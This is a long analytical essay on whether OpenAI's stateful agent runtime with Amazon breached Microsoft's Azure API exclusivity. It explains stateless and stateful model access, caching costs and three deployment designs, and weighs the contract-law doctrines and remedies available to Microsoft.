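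Some news reports blurred the distinction between hosting and distribution. Reuters called AWS the exclusive third-party cloud "provider" for Frontier, leaving out "distribution", and Business Today described the dispute as being about whether AWS could "host" the product. A reader of either would conclude that Amazon had won the right to host Frontier, which the announcement did not establish. At least under the published terms, Microsoft would have found it much harder to challenge an exclusive right to sell Frontier than a right to run it, because Azure's exclusivity was about hosting.

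### Which computers would run Frontier

OpenAI promised in its joint statement with Microsoft that Frontier would stay on Azure. That is hard to reconcile with its Amazon announcement of the same day, in which OpenAI wrote that the new Trainium capacity would "support demand for Stateful Runtime, Frontier, and other advanced workloads". Trainium chips are in Amazon's data centres, so it is not obvious why demand for Frontier would require them if Azure hosted it.

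GeekWire concluded that AWS would only sell Frontier, which would remain on Microsoft's infrastructure. This reading takes "distribution" literally and is the easiest to reconcile with the joint statement. The Trainium sentence fits less well, but "support demand for" is vague enough to allow it. OpenAI could have used the chips to train the models behind Frontier, or moved other work onto them to free capacity on Azure.

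The announcements are also compatible if different parts of Frontier ran in different places. Azure could have hosted the management software, which connects to company data and controls permissions, while the agents ran in the runtime on AWS. More Frontier customers would then mean more demand for Trainium. According to OpenAI's launch post, agents could run in a customer's own cloud, which partly supports this split. The April interview also supports it, because Altman listed a runtime environment and a management layer as separate things that large companies were asking for.

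Most detailed press reports said instead that hosting depended on who sold Frontier. According to Axios, Bedrock would handle inference for customers who bought Frontier from Amazon, while Azure would serve those who bought it from OpenAI. InfoQ gave the same account. Axios first reported that Microsoft would serve both groups, then corrected the story. The correction suggests that somebody with knowledge of the deal contacted the newsroom, although the editor's note does not say who. That makes the corrected version more credible than a reporter's guess. None of the three companies described this division by seller in its announcement.

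A division based on who sells the product is consistent with the joint statement only if the promise to Microsoft allowed further copies on another cloud, or if "first party products" meant only copies that OpenAI sold itself. Microsoft could reasonably object that Frontier is OpenAI's product no matter who sells it.

If OpenAI's promise to Microsoft covered every copy of Frontier, and AWS was to run complete copies for its own customers, the two announcements contradict each other. After a correction on 9 March, an article by the technology news site VentureBeat said that the Frontier application would stay on Azure, but also that for customers who bought it through AWS "the entire application is hosted and running off AWS". OpenAI is unlikely to have knowingly made incompatible promises to two of its largest investors on the same day. But if Microsoft thought the promise covered every copy,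 and had learned that Amazon planned to run some of them, its anger in March is understandable.

The most probable arrangement is the one Axios described, in which Bedrock runs at least the models for customers who bought through AWS. It has the best support in the reporting, explains the Trainium sentence, and matches what Garman later said about the runtime. But OpenAI had promised to keep stateless API calls on Azure, so Bedrock could run the models for Frontier without breaking that promise only if the agents' requests to the models were not stateless.

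## Stateless and stateful access to a model

An agent can remember last week's work and still send stateless requests to a model, because the software around the model may store the memory. OpenAI and Amazon did not make this clear when they announced their runtime. The Information reported the following week that their description had "generated confusion among AI buyers".

### Why a chat seems to remember

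A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The server converts each request into tokens and runs them through the model, which produces an answer one token at a time. The model's weights do not change during this process, so the model keeps no record of the exchange. If a customer sends "My order number is 4471" in one request and "What is my order number?" in the next, the model cannot give the number because the second request does not contain it.

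Chat applications solve this by storing the conversation themselves and sending the whole transcript to the model with each new message. OpenAI's documentation illustrates this with a knock-knock joke, where the developer includes the earlier lines in the request so that the model can continue it. The input and the answer together must fit within a limit called the context window. When a conversation outgrows it, the software has to drop or summarise the older parts.

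Suppose a chat has ten turns, and in each turn the user adds 500 tokens and the model answers with 500. The first request contains 500 tokens. The second contains the first question, the first answer and the new question, for a total of 1,500. Every later request is 1,000 tokens longer than the one before, so the tenth contains 9,500. Together the ten requests contain 50,000 input tokens, of which only 5,000 are new. The total for a chat of n turns is 500 × n², so doubling the length to 20 turns would quadruple the input to 200,000 tokens.

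Caching reduces the computation this repetition requires. A model calculates intermediate results for each token of its input, called key-value states, and uses them when it processes later tokens. Each token's results depend only on the text up to that point, so if two requests begin with the same text, the server can save the results for the shared beginning and reuse them. The customer still sends the full history in the same format, so the interface does not change, but the answer arrives sooner and costs less.

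Caching can cut the input cost of the ten-turn chat to about a third. OpenAI currently charges a tenth of the ordinary input price to read a cached token on most recent models, and 1.25 times the ordinary price to write one to the cache. The shared beginning must be at least 1,024 tokens long, so the first request is too short to cache. The second writes 1,500 tokens, and each of the other eight reads the tokens already cached and writes 1,000 more. That makes 500 tokens at full price, 9,500 cache writes and 40,000 cache reads, which together cost as much as 16,375 ordinary tokens. This assumes that the user replies before the cached results expire, which by default takes at least 30 minutes, and that each request reaches a machine that still has them.

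A server with a cache keeps some data between requests, and OpenAI describes this data as "application state". The API is still stateless in the usual sense, because every request contains everything the model needs. If the cached results are no longer available, the server recalculates them from the transcript, and the user notices at most a delay.

### What a stateful runtime adds

A developer who builds an agent on a stateless API has to write software to store the agent's history, run its tools, handle errors and resume interrupted work. OpenAI presented the Stateful Runtime Environment as a way to avoid most of this. The runtime would carry a "working context" from step to step.

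The working context includes the task's history and the state of its tools and workflow (which steps are complete, what each tool returned and what the agent is waiting for). It also includes the agent's identity and permissions, so that an agent with access to customer records does not later gain access to the payroll. Because the runtime saves this context as it runs, it can continue after an error instead of starting again. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, gave a similar list in a CNBC interview that Amazon quoted: memory, identity, and the ability to call tools and use computing resources.

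AWS gave more detail in April 2026, when it introduced the finished product, Bedrock Managed Agents. Anthony Liguori, a senior AWS engineer, divided an agent system into the model and the "harness", the software that carries out the model's tool requests and determines when to shorten the history. According to VentureBeat's *Amazon’s OpenAI gambit signals a new phase in the cloud wars*, the product has a layer for configuring the agent's skills, memory and tools, an environment on AWS computers where the agent works, and an API for interacting with it.

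Much of the technology for keeping state already existed. Garman told Stratechery that the two companies had built on AgentCore, AWS's set of components for agents, which includes memory, permissions and a safe place to run code. AWS customers were already using those components with other developers' models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)* explains that the harness came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

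### A refund that needs approval

A shop might use an agent to handle refunds and require a manager to approve any over €100. A customer wants €240 back for a broken coffee machine.

With a stateless API, the shop's programmers write the software that runs the task. It sends the model the complaint, the refund policy and a description of the available tools. The model cannot look up the order itself, so it outputs a request for the order details in a format the software recognises. The software looks up the order, adds the result to the transcript and sends everything back to the model. The model next outputs a request for the payment record, and the software does the same. On the third call, the model outputs a request for the manager's approval. The software saves the transcript in the shop's database, notifies the manager and stops.

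The next morning the manager approves. The software loads the transcript, adds the decision and makes a fourth call, and the model outputs an instruction to pay. After paying, the software makes a fifth call to get a message for the customer. The programmers also have to plan for failures. If the software crashes just after sending the money, it could pay twice when it restarts, unless it gave the payment a unique reference that the payment system can check.

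With a stateful runtime, the shop sets up the agent once, with its policy, its tools and an identity that cannot pay out more than €100 without approval. The shop's software then sends only the complaint and, a day later, the manager's decision. The runtime handles the rest between those two messages. The shop would still want unique payment references, because if a confirmation got lost, the runtime might be unable to tell reliably whether the payment went through.

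The shop saves a lot of programming, but the model does nearly the same work. The runtime, rather than the shop's software, now assembles the input for each call to the model. It still has to make about five calls, and each must include the complaint, the policy and the results so far. A shop could also use OpenAI's software library for developers, which stores sessions and can resume a run after an approval, to get some of these benefits without handing the whole task to a cloud provider.

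### State in the wrapper, not the model

A "stateful" system may therefore be a stateful wrapper around a model that starts afresh at every step. The German AI company Aleph Alpha describes this arrangement in its *Responses API* documentation. Its "Stateful Responses API" is a layer between the customer's application and the system that runs the model, which stores the conversation and reconstructs the full history for each request.

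AWS's own tools are even better evidence that the state is outside the models. Sessions in the AgentCore harness are "stateful by default", but customers can choose a model from Bedrock, OpenAI or Google, and AWS treats a change of model as a change of settings. The same harness can therefore provide state for several companies' models.

This supports the technical part of Microsoft's March 2026 argument that a business system on this scale could not work without stateless calls. At some point, software has to send the model a self-contained input. As with ChatGPT's internal requests, though, it is less clear that every such input counts as an "API call".

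OpenAI and Amazon could answer that the wrapper and the model had become one product. Altman told Stratechery that he no longer thought of the harness and the model as entirely separable. Liguori told VentureBeat that agents work best when developers train the model on the tools of its harness. This is a good reason to buy the two together, but the training ends before the shop's refund task begins, so it cannot give the model a record of what happened in that task.

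A provider could come closer to a stateful model by keeping a session's key-value states ready for as long as the session lasts, so that the model never has to reprocess the history. OpenAI does not promise this even for its own agent service. It warns in its documentation that maintaining a session "doesn't guarantee a cache hit", so the service must be able to rebuild the model's working state from the stored text.

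### The labels on OpenAI's own interfaces

OpenAI's older text interface, Chat Completions, leaves developers to manage the conversation history themselves. OpenAI now recommends the Responses API "because it's stateful". It saves each response for 30 days by default, and developers can continue a conversation by sending the new message with the previous response's ID. They can also store a conversation as a separate object that has no 30-day limit and works across devices and sessions.

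With stored responses, the customer in the ten-turn example would send 5,000 tokens over the network instead of 50,000. The model would still process all 50,000, and OpenAI would bill for them, less any discount for caching. The documentation contained the same billing rule in March 2026, during OpenAI's dispute with Microsoft. Azure works the same way. A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum, replying to a question from Cortaxiom (2026), explained that Azure rebuilds the full conversation on its servers and counts the earlier turns as input.

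The companies label this interface inconsistently. OpenAI calls the Responses API stateful on the same page where it describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Both descriptions are accurate, because the API stores the conversation and the model does not. Microsoft's *Generate responses with the Responses API* and AWS's *Responses API* also describe the interface as stateful. But when Liguori announced that OpenAI's models were coming to Bedrock, he included Chat Completions and Responses among the "stateless APIs". He was probably contrasting them with the much more elaborate runtime.

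A developer can switch the state off by setting the "store" option to false in a request to the Responses API on Bedrock. AWS then keeps neither the request nor the response, and the developer cannot continue the conversation by using its ID. The same model at the same address can therefore be stateful for one request and stateless for the next. If a contract relied on the word "stateless" without defining it carefully, a customer's choice of setting could determine which cloud was allowed to handle a request.

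With the newer Agents API, OpenAI also manages the agent's sessions, orders its work, shortens its history and recovers it after interruptions. That is most of what OpenAI had promised for the runtime on AWS. It still charges for the model at ordinary API rates. The service is both stateful and an API, so having memory does not prove that a product is a non-API product. Liguori himself called the February project "the SRE APIs", using the initials of the Stateful Runtime Environment.

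### Three possible designs

OpenAI and Amazon could have built the runtime in at least three ways. All three would give customers a stateful agent, but they differ in where the model runs and whether customers can reach it directly.

| Design | Where the data travels | Delay | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime on AWS, model on Azure | The input for every step goes to Azure and the output comes back | A trip between clouds for each model call | Connecting two clouds' security, logs and error handling |
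| Both on AWS, with no direct access to the model | Stays within AWS | No trip between clouds | Getting the models to run on AWS's computers and building the managed product |
| Both on AWS, with direct access to the model | Stays within AWS if the customer's software is there too | No trip between clouds | The same work on the models, plus a public API; customers can build their own agents or use the runtime |

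Splitting the work between AWS and Azure would have been the easiest option to start with. Garman said some AWS customers were already building agents with AgentCore and calling OpenAI's models outside AWS. Little data would have to move between the clouds, since even the 9,500-token request in the ten-turn example is only about 40 kilobytes at roughly four characters per token. If each trip between clouds added 50 milliseconds, a task with 200 model calls would take ten seconds longer, a small delay compared with the time the model would need to produce 200 answers.

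The larger problems would be security and reliability. In the refund example, the customer's complaint and payment record would leave AWS at every step. A bank would have to approve both clouds for its data, and an outage at either could stop the agent. OpenAI could reduce the traffic by storing the conversation on Azure, but that would put a second copy of the customer's records outside AWS. Amazon would also lose the income from running the model, which would not run on its Trainium chips.

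Running everything on AWS behind a managed product avoids these problems. Garman said the data would stay within the customer's virtual private cloud, an isolated part of the AWS network. This approach takes more work at the beginning. VentureBeat reported that Liguori had led eight weeks of technical work to bring OpenAI's models to Bedrock. "We had nothing eight weeks ago," he said. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* points out that customers may also find it harder to switch to another cloud if the stored state is not portable.

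A managed agent can provide nearly the same thing as direct access to the model. A developer might set up an agent with no tools, send it one document and ask for a summary. The result would be close to what a stateless API returns. OpenAI and Amazon could discourage this through pricing, technical limits or terms of use, but the runtime alone would not prevent it.

With direct access, developers can use the model without adopting the runtime. They can keep their existing software, change the address to which it sends requests and use an AWS key. Liguori considered this especially important because customers would not have to write anything new. Once OpenAI's models ran on AWS for the managed product, adding direct access probably took little extra technical work, since AWS announced limited previews of both products on the same day in April 2026. The reasons for offering only the managed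 product in the original deal therefore seem to have been mainly commercial and legal.

In February 2026, the companies did not say which design they had chosen. The joint statement with Microsoft suggested a split between clouds, and OpenAI's announced Trainium purchase suggested running the models on AWS. According to VentureBeat, Altman wrote at the time that "our stateless API will remain exclusive to Azure". As with Frontier, a managed product running entirely on AWS is consistent with all of this only if its internal requests to the model were not stateless API calls.

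Amazon told staff not to say that the runtime "enables access" to ChatGPT or "calls on" it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft considering suing OpenAI over Altman's recent deal with Amazon, report claims*. Amazon preferred phrases such as "powered by". The instruction suggests that Amazon wanted to avoid presenting the runtime as a way to reach OpenAI's models, but it does not show where those models would run.

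An embargo kept Stratechery from publishing until 28 April the interview in which Altman and Garman described the managed product. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) then confirmed that the agents would run "with all inference on Amazon Bedrock". OpenAI and Amazon had probably planned this from the start, given the Trainium purchase, but they could have changed the design between February and April, while OpenAI was still negotiating with Microsoft.

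## Whether the Amazon deal would have breached the contract

Microsoft had a serious argument that the Stateful Runtime Environment would break its contract with OpenAI if the models ran on Amazon's computers, but it could not be sure of winning. The company never published that argument. Its reported position and the October 2025 terms suggest four premises:

1. Azure had exclusive rights over API products that OpenAI developed with third parties.
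2. OpenAI was developing the runtime with a third party, Amazon.
3. The runtime would give customers' software access to OpenAI's models, which made it an API product.
4. No exception applied.

If all four are true, offering the runtime from AWS would have been a breach. OpenAI and Amazon had an answer to each, though some answers are much weaker than others.

### Whether Azure's rights stopped at stateless APIs

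OpenAI responded to the first premise by arguing that Microsoft's exclusivity covered only stateless access. Some outside observers accepted this. According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, a runtime environment falls outside Microsoft's right. Bickley, the analyst quoted by Network World, called the distinction a "loophole" that OpenAI was trying to exploit. He thought the February joint statement implied that stateful models "may be out of this exclusive IP scope".

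This answer is hard to sustain because OpenAI also calls the Responses API, its main interface for developers, stateful. If Azure's exclusivity didn't cover products with memory, OpenAI could have moved its main API to AWS without building anything new. Microsoft is unlikely to have agreed to that in October 2025 while telling investors that its API exclusivity would last until 2030. OpenAI could reply that the Responses API is stateless underneath, but so is the runtime.

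Microsoft's position has the opposite problem, because its argument that such a system needs stateless calls applies equally to ChatGPT, which Nadella had said OpenAI could run anywhere.

A court would have had to decide whether the runtime was more like ChatGPT or more like the API, because neither the runtime's memory nor its internal calls could settle the question.

### Whether OpenAI built the product with Amazon

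OpenAI and Amazon could hardly dispute this premise for the runtime. In announcing the partnership, OpenAI wrote that the two companies would "co-create" the system and were "jointly developing" it. The announcement also promised integration with AgentCore, AWS's own set of components for agents, which would have weakened any argument that Amazon supplied only infrastructure, as any cloud provider does for the products it hosts.

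By contrast, OpenAI introduced Frontier as its own product three weeks before the Amazon deal, and AWS's announced role was to distribute it. The October clause on products developed with third parties may therefore not have applied to Frontier. Microsoft would then have had to rely on its general API exclusivity or on the February promise that first-party products would stay on Azure.

In deathfuel's *Microsoft's Lawsuit Threat Against OpenAI Is a Bluff* (2026), one of the fullest public cases against Microsoft, the journalist Ankur Bhardwaj treated Frontier as plainly a non-API product. This is plausible, because managers use Frontier to supervise agents rather than to send requests to a model. But TechSpot described the runtime as something OpenAI was building for Frontier on Bedrock. If so, the version of Frontier that AWS sold would have contained a jointly developed component, which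 Microsoft could have challenged. The runtime was an easier target than Frontier itself, although press reports presented Frontier as the centre of the dispute.

### Whether the runtime gave access to the models

OpenAI and Amazon's best argument was that customers would be buying a working environment for agents, of which the model was one part. Similarly, a company that uses online accounting software depends on a database, but nobody would say it has bought access to the database. In its securities filing, Amazon referred to "certain services using OpenAI models" and not to the models themselves, which fits this description. According to The Decoder, summarising The Information, AWS intended to offer tools for developing AI applications, not to sell model APIs directly.

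Microsoft could reply that application developers are the very people who buy APIs. OpenAI's announcement called stateful developer environments "the next generation of how frontier models will be used" and said the runtime was for building applications and agents. Axios described the product as Amazon delivering OpenAI's algorithms to businesses with context, such as who had made a request and what they had asked before. On that description, the runtime is an API with useful additions.

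One way to draw the line is by who decides what the model receives. In ChatGPT, OpenAI writes the software that turns a user's question into input for the model, while with the API, the customer's programmers do this. The runtime is in between. The shop in the refund example would write the policy and connect its order system, and the runtime would assemble each request from these. But the shop could use the same runtime for deliveries or hiring by changing the instructions and tools, which makes the runtime more like the API. A finished refund agent that OpenAI and Amazon sold to shops would have been much more like ChatGPT.

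The test more favourable to OpenAI is whether it offered a product primarily as an API. Even under that test, the runtime was a doubtful case, because developers would set it up and their software would then send it work. Microsoft had the better argument on this point if the contract resembles the October announcement.

### Whether an exception applied

The published exceptions would have protected only parts of the Amazon deal. OpenAI could have offered a version of the runtime to US national security customers, and AWS could probably have run open-weight models inside it for anyone. But OpenAI and Amazon were planning to sell the runtime, with OpenAI's models, to AWS customers in general, and neither exception covers that. The exclusivity would also have ended if an expert panel had verified that OpenAI had achieved AGI, but no panel had done so.

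deathfuel also relied on Microsoft's disclosure in a securities filing that it had given up its right of first refusal, and predicted that this would materially weaken its case. But that right concerned OpenAI's purchases of computing, and giving it up did not affect Azure's API exclusivity.

### How courts read an unclear term

A judge would first ask whether the contract's wording had more than one reasonable meaning. If the contract defines "API product", that definition would probably decide most of the case. If it does not, the next step would depend partly on which state's law applies, which neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has made public. The equity letter between Amazon and OpenAI specifies Delaware law and Delaware's Court of Chancery, but those terms apply only to that letter.

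In *W.W.W. Associates v. Giancontieri* (1990), New York's highest court held that a party may not use outside evidence to create an ambiguity in a contract that is clear and complete on its face.

California's courts are more willing to consider outside evidence of what a contract means. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Thomas Drayage* (1968), a contractor that had promised to cover losses from injury to property damaged its customer's turbine while replacing the cover. The contractor wanted to show that both sides had meant only third parties' property. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have considered this evidence, even though the words seemed plain, because it might show that they could reasonably have the narrower meaning. California's Civil Code also requires judges to read technical words as people in the relevant business usually understand them. Software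 engineers could testify about "API" on that basis, but "API product" has no equally settled meaning.

The most useful evidence would be drafts and emails from before 28 October 2025 in which the two companies discussed products with memory. Statements made after signing are weaker evidence. Nadella's interview shows how one side understood the deal, but courts generally look for the meaning the parties expressed to each other. The February statement is stronger evidence than the interview because both companies published it.

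Courts sometimes read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, but this rule rarely decides disputes between large companies with their own lawyers. Amazon and OpenAI excluded the rule from their equity letter. Bickley thought the Microsoft agreement's provisions "lack absolute clarity" and that this was "likely by design". If he was right, the negotiators may never have agreed on where stateful products belonged, and a judge or jury would have had to choose between two reasonable readings.

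### "Always contemplated"

In the joint statement, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote that collaborations like the one with Amazon "were always contemplated under our agreements", and that Microsoft was "excited to see what they build together". A company that believed the deal breached its contract would not normally publish this. deathfuel pointed out that the statement contained no protest and no reservation of rights, the usual way for a company to make clear that it is not giving up a legal claim.

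But in the same statement the companies promised to keep stateless calls on Azure, even in collaborations with Amazon. This promise largely served the purpose of a reservation of rights, without the hostile tone. Microsoft could therefore have expected collaborations like Amazon's and still have objected to how this one was built.

The word "always" is also inaccurate if taken literally. GeekWire reported that OpenAI could not develop products jointly with third parties before October 2025, and OpenAI wrote that month that it could "now" do so. The sentence reads more like reassurance for investors and customers than a careful account of the contract.

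OpenAI might have gone further and argued that Microsoft had waived its rights. But a waiver is the deliberate surrender of a known right, and a statement that reasserts Azure's exclusivity is hard to read as one. Amazon also could not easily claim that the statement had misled it into the deal, because it signed its agreements on the day the statement appeared. It paid for its first $15 billion of shares later, on a date set for 31 March, but by then the Financial Times had reported the threat to sue.

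Microsoft's knowledge on 27 February matters more than the wording of its statement. If OpenAI had told Microsoft that the models would run on AWS, Microsoft's public enthusiasm would be strong evidence that it considered the design acceptable. If Microsoft expected calls to go to Azure, the statement looks like a record of an assurance that they would.

### "Powered by"

Amazon's advice to staff to say "powered by" rather than phrases such as "calls on" suggests the opposite. Briefly's *Inside Amazon's playbook for handling sensitive questions about its huge OpenAI deal* reports that Business Insider obtained the internal talking points for AWS's sales and marketing teams. Shopifreaks' *Amazon Prepared Internal Talking Points for Sales Teams to Navigate Sensitive Questions* (2026) adds that employees could also say that the runtime "integrates with" OpenAI's models, but could not describe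 it as a passthrough to GPT, OpenAI's family of language models.

Amazon told its staff not to say "enables access to", which is close to the wording Microsoft and OpenAI had used when they described Azure's exclusivity as covering stateless APIs that "provide access to" OpenAI's models. Somebody at Amazon very likely had the Microsoft contract in mind. The guidance was not a response to the published threat, because the newsletter summary appeared on 12 March, six days before the Financial Times story.

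It is much weaker evidence of a breach. If customers would not have direct access to the models, telling them otherwise would be false, and a careful company would stop its sales staff from doing so. OpenAI had drawn the same distinction publicly in February, when it promised AWS customers "access to the Runtime Environment, powered by OpenAI models" in its post about the runtime. The talking points also covered accusations of circular financing and Amazon's relationship with Anthropic, a rival AI developer in which Amazon had invested heavily, so they were partly an ordinary publicity exercise.

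Amazon was not a party to the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, so Amazon's choice of words cannot show what those companies meant by its terms. A court would also look at what the product did, whatever Amazon called it. The guidance would have been more useful to Microsoft in a separate claim against Amazon, where Amazon's knowledge of the contract would be an issue.

### The result for each design

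OpenAI and Amazon could have built the runtime in three ways, and Microsoft's chances in court depend heavily on which one they chose. The table assumes that the contract's terms roughly match what the companies published.

| Design | October wording | February wording | Microsoft's chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime on AWS, model on Azure | Breach only if the runtime is an API product and every part of it had to be on Azure | No breach | Poor |
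| Both on AWS, no direct access to the model | Breach if the runtime is an API product | Breach if the runtime's requests to the model are stateless API calls | Slightly better than even |
| Both on AWS, with direct access | Breach | Breach, at least for stateless requests | Very good |

If the model had run on Azure, OpenAI would have kept its February promise. Microsoft could still have complained that the memory and permissions of a jointly developed API product were on AWS. But Microsoft would have been paid for the inference, and a judge would have wondered why it had publicly described nearly the same arrangement as acceptable.

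If everything ran on AWS with no direct access to the models, Microsoft would have a slight advantage, because the runtime was meant to let developers build their own software on OpenAI's models. The February promise also supports Microsoft. If the runtime's own requests to the models did not count as stateless calls resulting from the collaboration, it is hard to see which calls the companies meant. OpenAI could answer that they meant calls made separately to its public API by an agent running on AWS, but those would hardly have needed a special promise naming Amazon. Microsoft's advantage would probably disappear if the contract itself limits the exclusivity to stateless APIs and does not define them broadly.

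OpenAI would have had little defence for offering direct access to its models through AWS, except for national security customers and open-weight models. An AWS customer could have sent a self-contained request to an OpenAI model on Amazon's computers and received an answer, a service that only Azure was supposed to provide. AWS announced this kind of access only on 28 April, the day after Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement.

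The product described in The Decoder's summary of The Information's March report matches the middle design. It would run OpenAI's models entirely on AWS, without the versions hosted by Microsoft, and would not sell model APIs. OpenAI and Amazon thus seem to have chosen the design that is hardest to judge from the published terms.

### The spirit and the letter

Microsoft executives complained that the plan violated the "spirit, if not the letter" of the agreement, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2026). They could have been conceding that the wording favoured OpenAI, or they could have meant that the plan violated the spirit and perhaps the letter too, which is how Tom's Hardware understood the phrase.

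US law partly protects the spirit of a contract through the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. This is an unwritten promise in every contract that neither side will destroy the other's ability to get what it bargained for.

Microsoft could have cited *Kirke La Shelle v. Paul Armstrong* (1933), a New York case about the theatre. A company was entitled to half the income from stage revivals of the play *Alias Jimmy Valentine*. The play's owners then sold the right to make a film with sound, a technology the parties had not considered when they signed their contract in 1921. New York's highest court agreed that the contract did not cover sound films, but held that the sale still broke the implied covenant because a talking film would ruin the market for revivals. Microsoft could have compared the runtime to the film. If developers moved from ordinary API calls to stateful environments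 on AWS, Azure's exclusivity would lose its value even if OpenAI never broke the contract's wording.

Delaware's Supreme Court set out the limits of the covenant in *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), calling it "a limited and extraordinary legal remedy". Two retired executives of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton held shares that the company had a contractual right to buy back at book value after two years. The company bought them back shortly before it sold a large part of its business, and the timing cost the two men about $60 million. The court ruled against them by three votes to two. The company had used a right that the contract expressly gave it, and the majority would not add a restriction that the executives had failed to negotiate.

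*Nemec* is closer to Microsoft's situation than the theatre case, in which sound films were new to the parties. OpenAI had offered developers the Assistants API, an interface that stored conversations, since November 2023. In October 2025, Microsoft could have asked for exclusivity over every product through which developers build on OpenAI's models. Instead, it agreed that non-API products could run on any cloud. If the runtime was a non-API product, a court following *Nemec* would be very unlikely to use the implied covenant to remove that permission. The covenant might have helped Microsoft more if the contract let OpenAI decide how to classify its products, since courts expect a party to use such discretion honestly.

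### Suing before the launch

In March 2026 the runtime was not yet on sale. A party can sue for breach before performance is due if the other side repudiates the contract, either by clearly refusing to perform or by doing something that makes performance impossible. Lawyers call this anticipatory breach.

The California Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in *Taylor v. Johnston* (1975). The owner of two mares had booked them to breed with a stallion in 1966, but the stallion's owners sold it and sent it to Kentucky. They first told the mares' owner that the booking was off, which was a clear repudiation, then agreed to honour it in Kentucky after he threatened to sue. After repeated postponements there, he gave up and used another stallion. The court held that he had acted too soon because the stallion's original owners had withdrawn their refusal, and the delays did not amount to a new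 one while there was still time to breed the mares that year.

OpenAI had done less than the stallion's owners, since it had never refused to respect Azure's exclusivity and had publicly promised, together with Microsoft, to keep stateless calls on Azure. Signing the Amazon contract might have made it impossible for OpenAI to perform its contract with Microsoft, but only if the Amazon contract, which is unpublished, required OpenAI to put an API product on AWS. The anonymous threat to sue "if they breach it" fits this legal position well.

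Microsoft could also have demanded a written assurance that OpenAI would perform, and treated a failure to answer as a repudiation. The Uniform Commercial Code, which most states have adopted, gives this right to buyers and sellers of goods. Whether the right applies to other contracts varies by state. In *Norcon Power Partners v. Niagara Mohawk* (1998), New York's highest court extended it to a long-term electricity contract, but not to all contracts. A court could reasonably extend it to a cloud agreement of similar length and complexity.

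The most suitable claim in March was probably a request for a declaratory judgment, in which a court states what a contract requires without first finding a breach. The federal Declaratory Judgment Act allows this when there is an "actual controversy", and most states have similar laws. Amazon and OpenAI had announced the runtime and expected to launch it within months, so the dispute was fairly concrete. A judge might still have wanted to know which design the companies had chosen before ruling.

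### The claim against Amazon

Amazon had promised Microsoft nothing, so Microsoft could not have sued it for breach of contract. The usual claim against an outsider is interference with contract. In New York, under *Lama Holding v. Smith Barney* (1996), Microsoft would have had to prove that:

- it had a valid contract with OpenAI;
- Amazon knew about the contract;
- Amazon intentionally caused OpenAI to break it, without justification;
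- OpenAI did break it;
- Microsoft suffered damage as a result.

California's version is somewhat easier to prove, because serious disruption of a contract can be enough without a breach. In New York, a claim filed in March would have been premature unless OpenAI had already breached the contract in a way that is not public.

Microsoft could easily have proved that Amazon knew of the contract. The October terms were public, the February statement named Amazon, and the staff guidance followed that statement's wording. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times reported that lawyers on both sides had been debating the meaning of "stateless" and "stateful", and that Amazon and OpenAI were building a system meant to work around the contract.

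Amazon could argue that it honestly believed the system complied. This would help its case but might not be a complete defence. Under the Restatement of Torts, a summary of US law that courts often follow, someone who knows the relevant facts can be liable despite misunderstanding their legal effect. But Amazon may not have known all the facts if OpenAI never showed it the clause.

It would have been harder to prove that Amazon caused the breach. The Restatement distinguishes between persuading someone to break a contract and accepting an offer from someone who has already decided to do so. OpenAI had its own reasons to sell through AWS, where many large companies keep their data. GeekWire found that Amazon and OpenAI had signed a confidentiality agreement in May 2023, so their discussions may have begun long before the deal, but that does not show which company proposed the runtime. Emails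 from the negotiations would be the most important evidence on this question.

Microsoft would have presented Amazon's $50 billion investment as the inducement for OpenAI to break its contract. Amazon might have relied on a defence that New York recognises for those protecting a financial stake in the company that breaks the contract. However, the state's highest court held in *White Plains Coat & Apron v. Cintas* (2007) that a competitor's ordinary wish to win business is not enough. Amazon agreed to buy its OpenAI shares on the same day that it signed the collaboration agreement, so it had little existing stake to protect.

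A case involving another power company would have given Amazon a better argument. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Bear Stearns* (1990), an investment bank had encouraged a water agency to seek a court ruling that it could end its long-term contract to sell electricity to Pacific Gas & Electric. The California Supreme Court held that the bank was not liable, because helping someone ask a court whether they can end a contract is not interference. The case would not have fully protected Amazon and OpenAI, because they planned to launch a product without first seeking a ruling. But Amazon could have argued that it had only helped OpenAI exercise its rights under the October agreement.

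Microsoft's lawyers had recently argued the other side of this doctrine, when Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI accused Microsoft of interfering with a contract. The judge threw out that claim in January 2026, MLex reported.

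## What Microsoft could win or lose by suing

Microsoft's most valuable win in court would have been an order keeping OpenAI's models off Amazon's computers. A judge could have made such an order permanent after a trial, but a trial was unlikely before late 2027, and companies were already choosing platforms for their AI agents in 2026. Microsoft therefore needed an order before trial, which is hard to get in a contract dispute.

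### What a court could order

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Damages are money that compensates for the loss a breach caused. A declaration only states what the contract requires, but a party that ignores one can expect to lose a later lawsuit over the breach.

| Remedy | What Microsoft would gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary injunction | Limits on the AWS product until the trial | Proving harm that money could not repair |
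| Permanent injunction | The same limits until the exclusivity ended | Available only after winning the case |
| Damages | Compensation for lost business | Proving how many customers Azure had lost |
| Declaration | A ruling on what "API product" covers | An unfavourable ruling would bind Microsoft too |

A judge could have ordered OpenAI to send the Stateful Runtime Environment's model calls to Azure while AWS ran everything else, instead of blocking the product completely. Some AWS customers were already building agents this way, so OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it was impossible. Microsoft would have kept its income from inference, and Amazon could still have launched a product, though a less profitable one.

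Seeking a declaration would have been Microsoft's least hostile option, but a judge might have ruled that a managed service for agents was not an API product. OpenAI could then have built similar services with Google and other cloud companies. While the clause remained untested, any cloud company considering such a deal had to allow for a possible lawsuit.

### Why lost exclusivity is hard to price

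US courts set contract damages by asking where the injured party would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The damages Microsoft could win therefore depended on how many AWS customers would otherwise have used OpenAI's models on Azure.

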